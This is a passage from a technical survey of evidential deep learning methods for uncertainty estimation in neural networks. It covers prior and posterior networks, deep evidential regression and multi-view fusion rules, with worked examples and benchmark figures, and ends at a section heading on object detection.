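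To test the networks on unfamiliar images, the researchers showed the digit networks letters from the notMNIST dataset and the CIFAR networks the five classes they had held out (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer). Every prediction on these images must be wrong, so a good network should spread its probability evenly. The researchers measured this by the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The evidential network came much closer to maximum entropy than the others in both tests, but the paper shows the results only as curves, with no AUROC or other summary number.

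They also tested adversarial inputs, which are images altered to cause mistakes. They made these with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the network's loss. They left out the deep ensemble because its training had included such images. On the altered digits, dropout sampling kept the highest accuracy but stayed confident when it was wrong. The evidential network made more mistakes, but its wrong predictions had high entropy. On the CIFAR classes, it was again the least confident in its errors.

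These results were striking for a network that needs only one pass, but they do not test vacuity. Sensoy and colleagues used entropy for all the methods to compare them fairly, and entropy does not distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. With three classes, evidence of (50, 50, 0) and evidence of (5, 0, 0) both give an entropy of 0.74, although the vacuities are 0.03 and 0.375. A network can also have high entropy on unfamiliar images because its predictions are uncertain for all images. A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), partly addressed this problem by plotting entropy separately for correct and incorrect predictions on familiar digits. The evidential network was much less confident in its errors than the softmax and Bayesian networks were in theirs.

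In Sensoy's online notebook, *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, the mean total evidence after 50 epochs on MNIST was 56 for test digits that the network classified correctly and 2.6 for those it got wrong, which correspond to vacuities of about 0.15 and 0.79. When a 0 and a 6 were laid on top of each other, softmax gave 0 a probability of 0.90, while the evidential network assigned no evidence to any digit and had a vacuity of 1. Its output was the same when the two digits were side by side and a person could easily read both. Abstaining is sensible there, since neither label would be right, but an observer with good evidence for both digits would have a conflicted opinion with low vacuity.

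### What comes from subjective logic

The 2018 method uses subjective logic to interpret the network's output, borrowing the names "belief" and "uncertainty" and the formulas that connect them to a Dirichlet. The activation, the loss and the penalty come from elsewhere. The network computes a new opinion for each image in a single pass, and never fuses two opinions, discounts one or updates one with a new observation. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer asked why the paper needed the theory of evidence, since a Dirichlet can be used in an ordinary Bayesian setting. This objection is hard to answer for a single network, because vacuity only restates the Dirichlet's total strength.

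Subjective logic doesn't require the prior weight to equal the number of classes. Chen and colleagues object to setting it that way because, with 100 classes, even 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the rest give that class a probability of only about 0.5. They treat the prior weight as a setting to tune instead.

The larger departure is in what counts as evidence. Ann's opinion of her supplier rested on ten deliveries, whereas an output of 8 for "cat" does not mean that anyone has observed eight cats in this photograph, or eight photographs like it. Sensoy and colleagues describe evidence more loosely, as the support the data provide for a class, and suggest that a pattern in the image can add to it. Gao and colleagues go further and say that "observation" might be a better word than "evidence".

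The notebook's figures suggest that the network's evidence is not a count of observations. With the squared-error loss, mean evidence on correctly classified test digits rose from 41 after epoch 10 to 56 after epoch 50. With the averaged cross-entropy it rose from 766 to about 15,000, and with the other alternative loss it ended at about 20,000. The notebook also changed the activation and the weight decay for those two runs, so the loss alone may not explain the difference. But all three networks learned from the same digits, and further passes through them added no new observations, so a count of observations would not have changed with the loss, the activation, the weight decay or the number of epochs.

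Two of the three original authors conceded a similar point in 2020, when Sensoy and colleagues wrote that earlier Dirichlet networks, including the 2018 method, had "failed to link the calculated Dirichlet parameters to the observations" and could still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. In a toy problem with two groups of points, the 2018 method gave high uncertainty near the boundary between the groups, as it should, but low uncertainty far from both. Their new version generated artificial inputs close to the training data and learned to distinguish each class from them, so that the evidence for a class would reflect how densely its training examples covered the region around an input.

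The 2020 paper also classed the 2018 method among those that estimate aleatoric uncertainty, although the original paper had said that vacuity measures epistemic uncertainty. Gao and colleagues report that most researchers still call vacuity epistemic. Later proofs, including those in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024), challenge that interpretation for a wide class of evidential losses. Shen, Ryu and colleagues use a version of the 2018 loss that penalizes the whole Dirichlet, including evidence for the correct class, which would raise the penalty in the three-class example from 0.265 to 1.77.

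## Prior networks, posterior networks and evidential regression, from 2018

The 2018 method trains only on labelled images from its own task, so the network is never trained on an input for which the right amount of evidence is zero. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) proposed adding such inputs to the training set. A prior network also outputs a Dirichlet distribution for each image, but it is trained to make the distribution sharp for labelled images from the task and flat for OOD images.

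### Sharp and flat targets

With three classes, the target for an image of the first class might be (98, 1, 1), and the target for every OOD image is (1, 1, 1). The researcher picks the total strength of the sharp target; Malinin and Gales used 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for MNIST. Training minimises the KL divergence from the target to the predicted Dirichlet, averaged over each collection of images.

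The parameters are exponentials of the network's scores, αₖ = exp(zₖ), so the mean of the Dirichlet is the softmax output. We can therefore treat an ordinary classifier as a prior network with an arbitrary total strength, since cross-entropy depends only on the mean. In a prior network, the training targets determine the strength.

Malinin and Gales distinguish three sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty is their name for aleatoric uncertainty, such as overlap between classes. Model uncertainty is doubt about the network's weights, which shrinks as the training data grow. Distributional uncertainty comes from a mismatch between the input and the training data. Many other researchers would call both model and distributional uncertainty epistemic. If π is a vector of class probabilities and w stands for the weights, the prediction averages over both:

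P(class | input) = ∫∫ P(class | π) × p(π | input, w) × p(w | data) dπ dw.

The three factors represent data, distributional and model uncertainty, in that order. Separating them is useful because high distributional uncertainty is a reason to collect more data similar to the input, while more examples of an ambiguous image would not make it clearer. In practice, a prior network uses a single set of weights, so it leaves out model uncertainty.

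An image that fits three classes equally well should get something like (34, 34, 34), and an unfamiliar image should get (1, 1, 1). Both have the same mean, so only the total strength distinguishes them.

### Reversing the divergence

Malinin and Gales (2019) showed in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* that the original loss does not produce this result for ambiguous images. Suppose two classes have target parameters (101, 1) and (1, 101), and identical images carry each label half the time. The average target is then a mixture with peaks at 0 and 1. The KL divergence from the target to the prediction is large wherever the target has probability and the prediction has almost none, so the prediction has to cover both peaks. The best-fitting Beta distribution has parameters of about (0.21, 0.21) and is concentrated near 0 and 1. Its total strength is 0.42, lower than the 2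 of a flat Beta.

The 2019 paper uses the reverse divergence, from the prediction to the target. Its average over the labels equals a constant plus the divergence from the prediction to a single Dirichlet, whose parameters are the averages of the targets' parameters. Here those averages are (51, 51), which give a sharp distribution around an even split, as intended.

Mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty used for ensembles, reflects the difference. It is 0.19 for the flat Beta, 0.005 for Beta(51, 51) and 0.46 for Beta(0.21, 0.21). A network trained with the original loss would therefore assign higher epistemic uncertainty to a familiar but ambiguous image than to an out-of-distribution image.

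This probably explains an odd result in the 2018 paper. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to handwritten digits, in both training and testing, and then tried to distinguish them from the handwritten characters of the Omniglot dataset. Mutual information gave an AUROC of 0.22, much worse than guessing. Differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet density is, gave 0.998. A Beta with parameters (0.21, 0.21) has high mutual information but low differential entropy, because its probability is concentrated in two narrow regions.

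The original loss also reduced accuracy. Used alone, it gave an error rate of 14.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.5% for the reverse divergence and 8.0% for an ordinary network. In 2018, Malinin and Gales had kept the error at 8.5% by adding a cross-entropy term. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the error rate was 28.1% with the reverse divergence and 30.4% for an ordinary network.

After reversing the divergence, the researcher still chooses the amount of evidence in advance. The ambiguous images in the example should therefore get a total strength of 102 whether the training set holds ten of them or ten thousand.

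### The cost of choosing OOD examples

Training a prior network requires a supply of unfamiliar images. For the digits, Malinin and Gales generated artificial ones with a simple statistical model, increasing its variance so that the samples fell around the edge of the real data. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects. When they trained a network on CIFAR-100, they took the OOD images from TinyImageNet, another set of object photographs. That network separated CIFAR-100 perfectly from the scene photographs of the LSUN dataset, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.58, while an ensemble reached 0.77. Malinin and Gales attribute the poor result to the classifier's limited accuracy and the choice of OOD images.

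Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, measured this dependence by training two prior networks on digits, each with a different OOD set. They scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 1 is perfect. The network trained with random noise as the OOD set scored 0.54 on Japanese characters and 0.72 on pictures of clothing. The one trained with clothing scored 0.78 on the characters and, as expected, 1.00 on clothing. Both scored 0.09 when the researchers deliberately left the characters' pixel values in the range 0–255 instead of rescaling them to 0–1, although these inputs were further from the training data than any others in the test.

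Charpentier and colleagues argue that no collection of examples can fix this, because "everything else" is infinitely large and people rarely know their anomalies in advance. They add that nothing limits the total evidence a prior network outputs, so it may take any value in a region with no training images of either kind.

Control over the targets is an advantage when unfamiliar inputs are easy to make. In 2019, Malinin and Gales used adversarial images in place of OOD ones, with a target that favoured the correct class but was much wider than for a natural image. An attacker who knows about the defence must change the predicted class while keeping the total strength at its usual level. In tests on CIFAR-10, which covered one family of attacks, this took far more computation than attacking an ordinary network or one with dropout sampling.

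### Evidence from a density model

A posterior network, the alternative that Charpentier and colleagues proposed, needs no OOD images. An encoder network first turns the input into a short list of features z. For each class, a density model then estimates how common such features are among the training images of that class. The model is a normalizing flow, which transforms a simple distribution, such as a normal, by invertible steps, so that its density is easy to compute and always integrates to one. If class k has Nₖ training images, its Dirichlet parameter is

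αₖ = 1 + Nₖ × p(z | k).

The evidence for class k integrates to exactly Nₖ over the whole feature space. Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget. Raising the evidence around the training images leaves less for the rest of the space.

Suppose there are 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, and z has two dimensions. Each class follows a round normal distribution with unit variance in each dimension, and the two centres are 4 units apart. Each class's density is 1/(2π), or about 0.159, at its centre. At distance r from the centre, this is multiplied by exp(−r²/2).

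| Position of the input | Evidence for cat, dog | Probability of cat | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the cats | 159, 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.012 |
| Halfway between the centres | 21.5, 21.5 | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| 4 units beyond the cats, away from the dogs | 0.05, 0 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

The ambiguous input has plenty of evidence, evenly divided, while the unfamiliar one has almost none. Doubling the training set would double all the evidence, as expected of a count.

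The numbers are still not counts in the ordinary sense, because a density depends on the units of the features. If the encoder stretched both dimensions by a factor of two, the evidence at the centre of the cats would fall from 159 to 40, even with the same images and labels. With six dimensions instead of two, it would be about 4. The absolute vacuity of a posterior network therefore depends partly on how its encoder happens to lay out the features.

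The encoder and the flows are trained together. Their loss is the average cross-entropy under the Dirichlet minus a small multiple of the Dirichlet's entropy. Subtracting the entropy is equivalent to penalizing the Dirichlet's KL divergence from the flat distribution. Bayes' rule would give the two terms equal weight, but Charpentier and colleagues set the entropy's weight to 0.00001 and report that the results hardly depend on it.

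To find out how much each part contributed, they removed the parts one at a time on a dataset of motor measurements, holding out some fault types as unfamiliar inputs. The full network's detection score was 0.89. Replacing the loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it to 0.83. Removing the density model lowered it to 0.31 and reduced accuracy from 98% to 55%.

A posterior network needs one density per class, which becomes awkward with hundreds of classes. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, use a single density for all the training data. A separate output supplies the class probabilities, and the density sets only the total evidence n:

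αₖ = 1 + n × pₖ, with n = B × p(z).

The budget B grows with the number of feature dimensions, which in trials helped the density cover larger volumes. The same method works for numbers and counts, such as bicycle rentals per hour. In every case, the output is a weighted average of a fixed starting assumption and the network's prediction, with n as the weight on the prediction.

They also proved that the evidence tends to zero far from the data. The proof builds on the same property of ReLU networks as Hein and colleagues' theorem about overconfidence. As an input is scaled up without limit, its features also grow without limit. A well-behaved density then tends to zero, and so does the evidence. The theorem assumes that, within each region where the network is linear, no feature is a linear combination of the others.

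Like the earlier theorem, this one concerns inputs that grow without bound, and it guarantees little about photographs with ordinary pixel values. The network may still give an unfamiliar photograph features similar to those of familiar ones. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects by shape, which will probably miss even a drastic change of colour if its features carry no information about colour. They consider it reasonable to define "unfamiliar" relative to the task, but a user who wants to catch every kind of anomaly would disagree.

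Their ensemble version adds up the evidence of its members. In subjective logic this is cumulative fusion, and it suits sources with separate observations. Because the members all learn from the same images, five of them would count each image about five times. Averaging fusion would be safer if the total is meant to represent an amount of data.

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, returned to the problem from the side of the 2018 method. Its evidence depends on the regularizer strength, and does not respond to how many training examples lie near an input. They argue that in a small neighbourhood of an input x, a training set of n examples should contain about n × p(x) of them, of which a share P(k | x) belongs to class k. That gives

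αₖ = 1 + n × p(x) × P(k | x),

if the starting assumption is flat. For the input halfway between cats and dogs, n is 2,000, the overall density is 0.0215 and each class has probability 0.5, so each again gets 21.5 units of evidence. By Bayes' rule, this formula and that of the posterior network always agree if the densities and probabilities are exact.

Carlotti and colleagues differ in practice by training the classifier and the density model separately. Any classifier will work, even a random forest, and the density model cannot affect its accuracy. Separate training also makes it easy to see what each part contributes. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the density lowered the AUROC to 0.50 on both OOD sets. Removing the classifier did not change the AUROC. Leaving out n preserved the accuracy and the ranking, but the Brier score on familiar images rose from 0.10 to 0.77 because the starting assumption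 outweighed the evidence. So the density alone detects OOD images, and the Dirichlet pulls the predicted probabilities back towards an even split when the density is low.

Carlotti and colleagues proved that, as n grows, the Dirichlet narrows onto the true class probabilities. The proof requires both models to converge on the truth, which is a strong assumption for the density model. For CIFAR-10, they fitted normal distributions to 640 features of a trained network, so the size of n × p(x) depends heavily on the units of those features. They compared the method with posterior networks but not with natural posterior networks, which already combined a single density with separate class probabilities. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from training the two parts separately.

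### Regression with four outputs

Many networks predict a number, such as the distance to an object, instead of a class. The usual first-order distribution is then a normal with mean μ and variance σ², and a second-order distribution has to cover both. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, use the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which plays the same role for the normal as the Dirichlet does for class probabilities. The network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β. The variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β, and given σ², the mean μ is normal around γ with variance σ²/ν. This leads to three simple formulas:

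- prediction: γ
- aleatoric variance: β/(α − 1)
- epistemic variance: β/(ν(α − 1))

For example, outputs of γ = 10, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8 give a prediction of 10, with an aleatoric variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 1. The epistemic variance is always the aleatoric variance divided by ν.

To get a loss, Amini and colleagues average the normal distribution over all values of μ and σ². The result is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. It is centred on γ, with 2α degrees of freedom and a squared width of β(1 + ν)/(να). The first part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the Student-t density at the observed value y.

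The second part discourages evidence on wrong predictions. Amini and colleagues could not copy the 2018 penalty, because the divergence to a normal-inverse-gamma with zero evidence is undefined, and because a number has infinitely many wrong values instead of K − 1 wrong classes. They multiply the error by the evidence instead:

penalty = |y − γ| × (2ν + α).

"Deep Evidential Regression" interprets 2ν + α as the total number of imaginary observations. The weights look reversed, because under Bayes' rule each real observation raises ν by 1 and α by 1/2, so ν and 2α each count observations.

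The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Likelihood | Divergence or penalty | OOD training data | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method | Categorical | KL to flat, correct class excluded | No | Network output |
| Prior network, 2018 | Categorical | KL from target to prediction | Yes | Target set by hand |
| Prior network, 2019 | Categorical | KL from prediction to target | Yes | Target set by hand |
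| Posterior network | Categorical | Entropy term, equal to KL to flat | No | One density per class |
| Natural posterior network | Categorical, normal or Poisson | Entropy term | No | One density for all data |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts | Categorical | None needed | No | One density, trained separately |
| Deep evidential regression | Normal | Error times evidence | No | Network output |

*Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extends prior networks to regression and describes how to train one network to reproduce the spread of an ensemble's predictions. The ensemble supplies the second-order information that labels lack, but this approach requires training the ensemble first.

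### The trade-off between ν and β

Labels cannot settle all four of Amini and colleagues' outputs. For a given γ and α, the Student-t distribution depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. Take α = 2:

| ν | β | β(1 + ν)/ν | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 2 | 0.182 | 1.82 | 10 |

Both settings give the same distribution for y, so they fit every dataset equally well. The total variance is 2 in both cases. The network can learn this total from the labels, but not how to divide it.

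The penalty does distinguish between them, but on a poor basis. The factor 2ν + α is 4 in the first row and 2.2 in the second, so the second has the lower penalty whenever there is any error. Lowering ν further, with a matching reduction in β, keeps the fit the same and reduces the penalty again. In the limit, ν and β are both zero, so the aleatoric variance is zero and all the uncertainty counts as epistemic, even if the data are pure noise.

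Nis Meinert, Jakob Gawlikowski and Alexander Lavin raised this problem in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022). They objected that others had already applied and recommended the method for medicine and other safety-critical uses, based on simple demonstrations with a single target variable. They attributed its apparent success to patterns in how the predicted uncertainties converge. Shen and colleagues likewise conclude from the critique that the loss has a degenerate optimum and that the good results are probably an artefact of optimisation. If so, the reported split depends on the path training takes and when it stops, and a longer run or a different learning rate could change it without changing the fit.

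Most of the original benchmarks could not have revealed this. Amini and colleagues tested nine public datasets and reported the best or equal-best negative log-likelihood on all of them, in about a third of the time that five dropout samples or five ensemble members took. But negative log-likelihood depends only on the Student-t distribution, so it would be identical for the two rows above. Their toy problem was a better test of the split. The network learned a noisy cubic curve between −4 and 4, and its epistemic uncertainty grew outside that range, as it should. This result is encouraging, but a curve with one input is weak evidence of how the method would behave on camera images.

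*DeepUQ* (2024) uses a modified loss that divides the error in the penalty by the width of the Student-t distribution, so the penalty no longer depends on whether the target is in metres or millimetres. The loss still can't determine how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic, because the width is the same at every point along the trade-off and a smaller ν still reduces the penalty. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) extends the method to predicting several numbers at once, but this doesn't solve the problem either, because the epistemic variance is again the aleatoric variance divided by a separate evidence parameter.

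Natural posterior networks avoid the trade-off by using a single number n, computed from the density of the features, to set both ν = n and α = n/2. For an input with n equivalent to 100 observations, the epistemic variance is 1% of the aleatoric variance, and the network cannot shift variance from one to the other without also changing the density. In one of Charpentier and colleagues' tests, networks that had learned to estimate depth in indoor scenes had to recognise street scenes as unfamiliar. When the scenes were ranked by epistemic uncertainty, the natural posterior network scored 0.93 and evidential regression 0.63, although their depth estimates were about equally accurate.

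## Combining evidential networks across several views of the data, from 2021

The evidential networks described so far make little use of subjective logic's fusion rules. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses fusion to combine several descriptions of the same object, called views, such as a photograph and a caption. Earlier methods mostly gave each view a fixed weight, but Han and colleagues argued that a view's quality varies from case to case. For example, a magnetic resonance image may be enough to diagnose one patient, while another needs a positron emission scan. The uncertainty mass in each view's opinion can set that view's weight case by case.

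### One network per view

Each view has its own evidential network, which turns K evidence values into an opinion as in the 2018 method. Dempster's rule then merges the opinions. In its full form the rule handles masses on any set of classes, and there are about 2^K such sets. Han and colleagues use a reduced form that keeps only the K single classes and the uncertainty mass. For views 1 and 2,

bₖ = (b₁ₖb₂ₖ + b₁ₖu₂ + b₂ₖu₁)/(1 − C), u = u₁u₂/(1 − C),

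where the conflict C is the sum of b₁ᵢb₂ⱼ over all pairs of different classes i and j. Further views are merged in one at a time, in any order. In terms of evidence, the rule is

eₖ = e₁ₖ + e₂ₖ + e₁ₖe₂ₖ/K.

Suppose the networks output evidence (8, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0) for three classes, with vacuities of 0.25 and 0.5. The fused evidence is (19, 1, 0), because the product term adds 8 to the two views' total of 11 for the first class. The fused vacuity is 3/23, or about 0.13.

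All the networks train together. The loss for one opinion combines the averaged cross-entropy and the penalty from the 2018 paper:

L(α) = ψ(S) − ψ(α_c) + λ × KL,

where c is the correct class and λ rises slowly from 0 to 1. The total loss is L for the fused opinion plus L for each view's own opinion. In the example, if the first class is correct, the cross-entropy terms are 0.143 for the fused opinion and 0.302 and 0.45 for the views. Training each view separately as well should keep a weak network from relying on a strong one.

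### Accuracy and the noise test

Han and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, mostly using features that other programs had already extracted from the images. They compared it with dropout sampling, a deep ensemble, an attention-based method and the 2018 method, each of which received only its best single view. In a longer paper, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion*, added a joint "pseudo-view". This joins the features of all the views into one input for an extra network, whose opinion is then fused with the rest. The accuracies, in percent, were:

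| Dataset | Views | Best single-view rival | Fused views | With joint view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Birds (CUB) | 2 | 90.2 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Faces (PIE) | 3 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| Objects (Caltech101) | 2 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| Scenes (Scene15) | 3 | 53.0 | 67.7 | 71.6 |
| Human actions (HMDB) | 2 | 59.9 | 65.3 | 69.4 |

The large gains on faces and scenes show that extra views help, but not that Dempster's rule is the best way to use them. A fairer comparison gave the other methods all the views, joined into one input. In that comparison, Han and colleagues describe their results on clean data only as competitive. On food photographs with text from web pages, fusion reached 91.3% and the 2018 method with joined features reached 90.5%.

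When some views were corrupted, accuracy fell sharply for the rival methods and much less for the fused networks, though the papers show this only as curves. In 2021 the researchers added random noise to half of the views. In 2022 they added it to one view, or to three of the six for the digits. The combination rule should limit the loss of accuracy if noise reduces the evidence a network outputs, because a nearly vacuous opinion barely changes the combined result.

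### When views contradict each other

A view can also be wrong and confident, for instance if someone has attached the wrong caption to a photograph. Dempster's rule handles this case badly, because fused uncertainty can never exceed that of either view. The proof takes two lines. All the products of masses add up to one, so

1 − C = Σ b₁ₖb₂ₖ + u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂ ≥ u₁ + u₂(1 − u₁) ≥ u₁.

Therefore u = u₁u₂/(1 − C) ≤ u₂, and by symmetry u ≤ u₁.

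With two classes, two views that contradict each other might have beliefs (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), each with an uncertainty mass of 0.1. Then C = 0.81, each fused belief is 0.09/0.19 = 0.474, and u falls to 0.01/0.19 = 0.053. The fused opinion has about half the uncertainty mass of either view, although at least one view must be badly wrong.

Han and colleagues proved in 2022 that fusion lowers uncertainty, but they also wrote that conflict increases it. Both statements hold if "increases" means relative to the case where the views agree. If both views had given (0.9, 0), the fused uncertainty would have been 0.01. Conflict raises it to 0.053, which is still below the original 0.1.

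A user would see from the projected probabilities, 0.5 each, that the answer is in doubt, while the low vacuity, u, would be misleading. Han and colleagues label a prediction uncertain when u exceeds the largest belief. On one set of indoor scenes, leaving out such predictions cut the error rate from 38.7% to 18.7%. But the contradictory example would count as certain under this test, because its u of 0.053 is far below its largest belief of 0.474.

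### Averaging and discounting

Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, argued that an unreliable or conflicting view should raise uncertainty. They give the example of two observers who watch someone draw coloured balls from a box. One of them cannot tell red from green, but nobody knows which. When one reports red and the other green, there is no reason to become more certain. Their method replaces Dempster's rule with averaging fusion, which takes the mean of the evidence. It also adds a training loss on conflict, using the measure from trust revision extended to K classes:

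c = ½ Σ |P₁ₖ − P₂ₖ| × (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂).

They created conflicts in the test data by adding noise to some views and replacing others with views of a different class. Their method was 84.0% accurate on the altered faces, compared with 61.7% for the 2021 method, and 57.0% accurate on the altered scenes, compared with 42.3%. They attribute their gains on unaltered data to the training loss, so averaging may not be the main reason for the gains on altered data either.

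Averaging doesn't produce the increase in uncertainty that Xu and colleagues wanted. As with cumulative fusion, the combined uncertainty mass depends on how certain the views are, not on whether they agree. The combined uncertainty is higher than a confident view's if the other view is less certain, but if two equally confident views contradict each other, it is the same as theirs.

Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, pointed this out and proposed using the conflict c to discount the opinions first. Each view keeps a share of its belief equal to the product of the terms (1 − c) over all the other views, and the rest goes to uncertainty. The method then averages all the opinions at once. With three views, one that contradicts the other two loses the most belief. With only two, both lose the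 same share, since nothing indicates which is wrong. For two views with an uncertainty mass of 0.1 each, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Belief in each class, contradiction | u, contradiction | u, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| Cumulative | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Averaging | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Discounted averaging | 0.122 | 0.756 | 0.100 |

Bezirganyan and colleagues then tested whether the fused uncertainty could pick out inputs in which they had swapped one view for that of another class. The AUROCs were:

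| Rule | Objects | Digits | Faces | Birds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Cumulative | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Averaging, all at once | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Discounted averaging | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Averaging, which Xu and colleagues had introduced to deal with conflict, did no better than guessing. Dempster's rule did somewhat better on objects and digits, as expected, because its uncertainty is higher under conflict than under agreement. Discounting worked well where the views were confident but hardly at all on birds and scenes, where at least one view was already so uncertain that the measured conflict stayed low. The choice of rule had little effect on accuracy, so a designer could also keep any of these rules and report c as a separate warning.

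Others learn how much to discount. *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion* (2024) trains discount factors for data in which some views are missing and have to be filled in. Lu, Buntine and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Conflicting Views*, estimate trust in each view separately for every input. Results in later benchmarks vary on how much this helps. On scene recognition, the method of Lu and colleagues scored 68% compared with 76% for the 2021 method in one comparison, and 70% compared with 66% in another.

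*Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026) identifies a different problem: a view may contain only enough information to narrow the answer to a group of classes. The colour-blind observer, for example, can accurately report only "red or green". The full form of Dempster's rule allows a mass of 0.9 on that pair, and combining it with a report of 0.9 on red would give 0.9 for red with no conflict. The reduced rule doesn't allow mass on pairs, so the observer's network has to divide its evidence between red and green.

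### Whether evidence is on the same scale

Fusion also assumes that ten units of evidence mean the same in every view. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, show that training does not ensure this. Increasing all of a network's evidence by the same factor leaves the relative support for the classes unchanged but lowers the vacuity, so the network gains influence. In a toy experiment, changing the depth of one network considerably altered its evidence for the same input. They instead weight the views using a separate "router" network that takes all the views as input.

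On six datasets, the router was on average 0.91 percentage points more accurate than the best of three methods that weight views by their own uncertainty. A network's weight on a given input had a correlation of only 0.18 with whether it was right, while its average weight and overall accuracy had a correlation of 0.78. The router therefore seems to have learned mainly which views are generally good, and less about judging which to trust for a particular input, the original aim of trusted fusion.

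The same study measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. The mean error across eight datasets was 18 percentage points for the router, 40 for the 2021 method and 61 for Xu and colleagues' averaging. On handwritten digits, averaging was right 98% of the time but had a calibration error of 65 points, so its mean confidence was about 33%.

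These networks are thus severely underconfident, although double counting should make them overconfident. A likely reason is the prior weight of K, which keeps probabilities low when there are many classes, such as the 68 people in the face dataset. The product term in Dempster's rule partly offsets this by inflating the evidence, which may be why the 2021 method is better calibrated than averaging. If so, its better calibration comes from two errors that partly cancel, and doesn't show that its evidence is correct.

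### Whether the views are independent

Dempster's rule requires independent sources. In the reduced form of the rule, the combined plausibility of a class, bₖ + u, is proportional to the product of its plausibilities in the separate views. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods in the same way, provided that the views are independent within each class. Among captioned photographs of cats, for example, the clarity of the picture should be unrelated to the quality of the caption.

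Most of the benchmark views do not meet this condition. The three views of a face are measurements of one photograph, and the two views in Caltech101 are the outputs of two networks given the same picture. Poor lighting or an odd pose therefore affects every view of an image. The joint pseudo-view contains the other views' features, so it must repeat some of their evidence. A photograph and a separately written text are closer to being independent, as are sensors that fail for different reasons.

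Trained networks are fixed functions of their views, so if two views are independent within each class, the outputs are too, even when the networks were trained on the same labels. But all the networks learn from the same examples, as in an ensemble of posterior networks. If evidence is a count of observations, adding theirs counts each example once per view, even if the views come from independent sensors. Training on the fused opinion could teach the networks to output less evidence to compensate, but the loss on each view's own opinion pulls the evidence towards the amount that would be right without fusion.

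Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification*, tested dependence directly by adding exact copies of existing views, which contain no new information. With four copies, the average accuracy of Xu and colleagues' method over four datasets fell by 33 percentage points. They also tested a baseline that averaged the views' outputs on a three-class toy problem. Two near-copies of one view raised confidence in the class it recognised by 5.6 points, while accuracy fell slightly. For a class that only another view could recognise, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 11.2. Repeated evidence can therefore cause overconfidence about some classes and underconfidence about others, even when outputs are averaged.

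Their own method discounts views whose evidence is similar and learns the final weights with a small network. Its accuracy fell by only 3.4 points with four copies. But independent views can also give similar evidence. A sharp photograph of a cat and an accurate caption should both give strong evidence for "cat". The method would discount them for agreeing, even if they were independent and their agreement was a good reason for confidence. Dependent views tend to fail on the same examples, which can be measured over many labelled cases but not from the outputs for a single input.

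## Evidential networks in driving and medical imaging

A car's software has to process each camera image before the situation on the road changes. Dropout sampling and ensembles multiply this work. In *EvCenterNet*, Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues (2023) timed four versions of an object detector on the same graphics card. The plain detector processed 20.6 images a second and the evidential version 18.7, while five passes with dropout processed 4.2 and an ensemble of five networks 4.1. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.7 metres between images at the evidential version's speed and 3.4 metres at the ensemble's. *ELLIPSE* (2026), which plans paths for robots, gives the delay from repeated passes as a reason to prefer an evidential network.

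Repeated passes have another drawback in street scenes. Each pass produces its own set of boxes around objects, and the software must match the boxes that describe the same car before it can measure how much the passes differ. In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), dropout and ensembles did worse than single-pass methods at three-dimensional detection, largely because this matching is hard in crowded scenes. Doubling the passes from 6 to 12 did not help.

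Methods other than evidential networks can also be fast. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) gets several sets of predictions from a single pass through one type of detector and performs about as well as dropout sampling.

### Detecting objects

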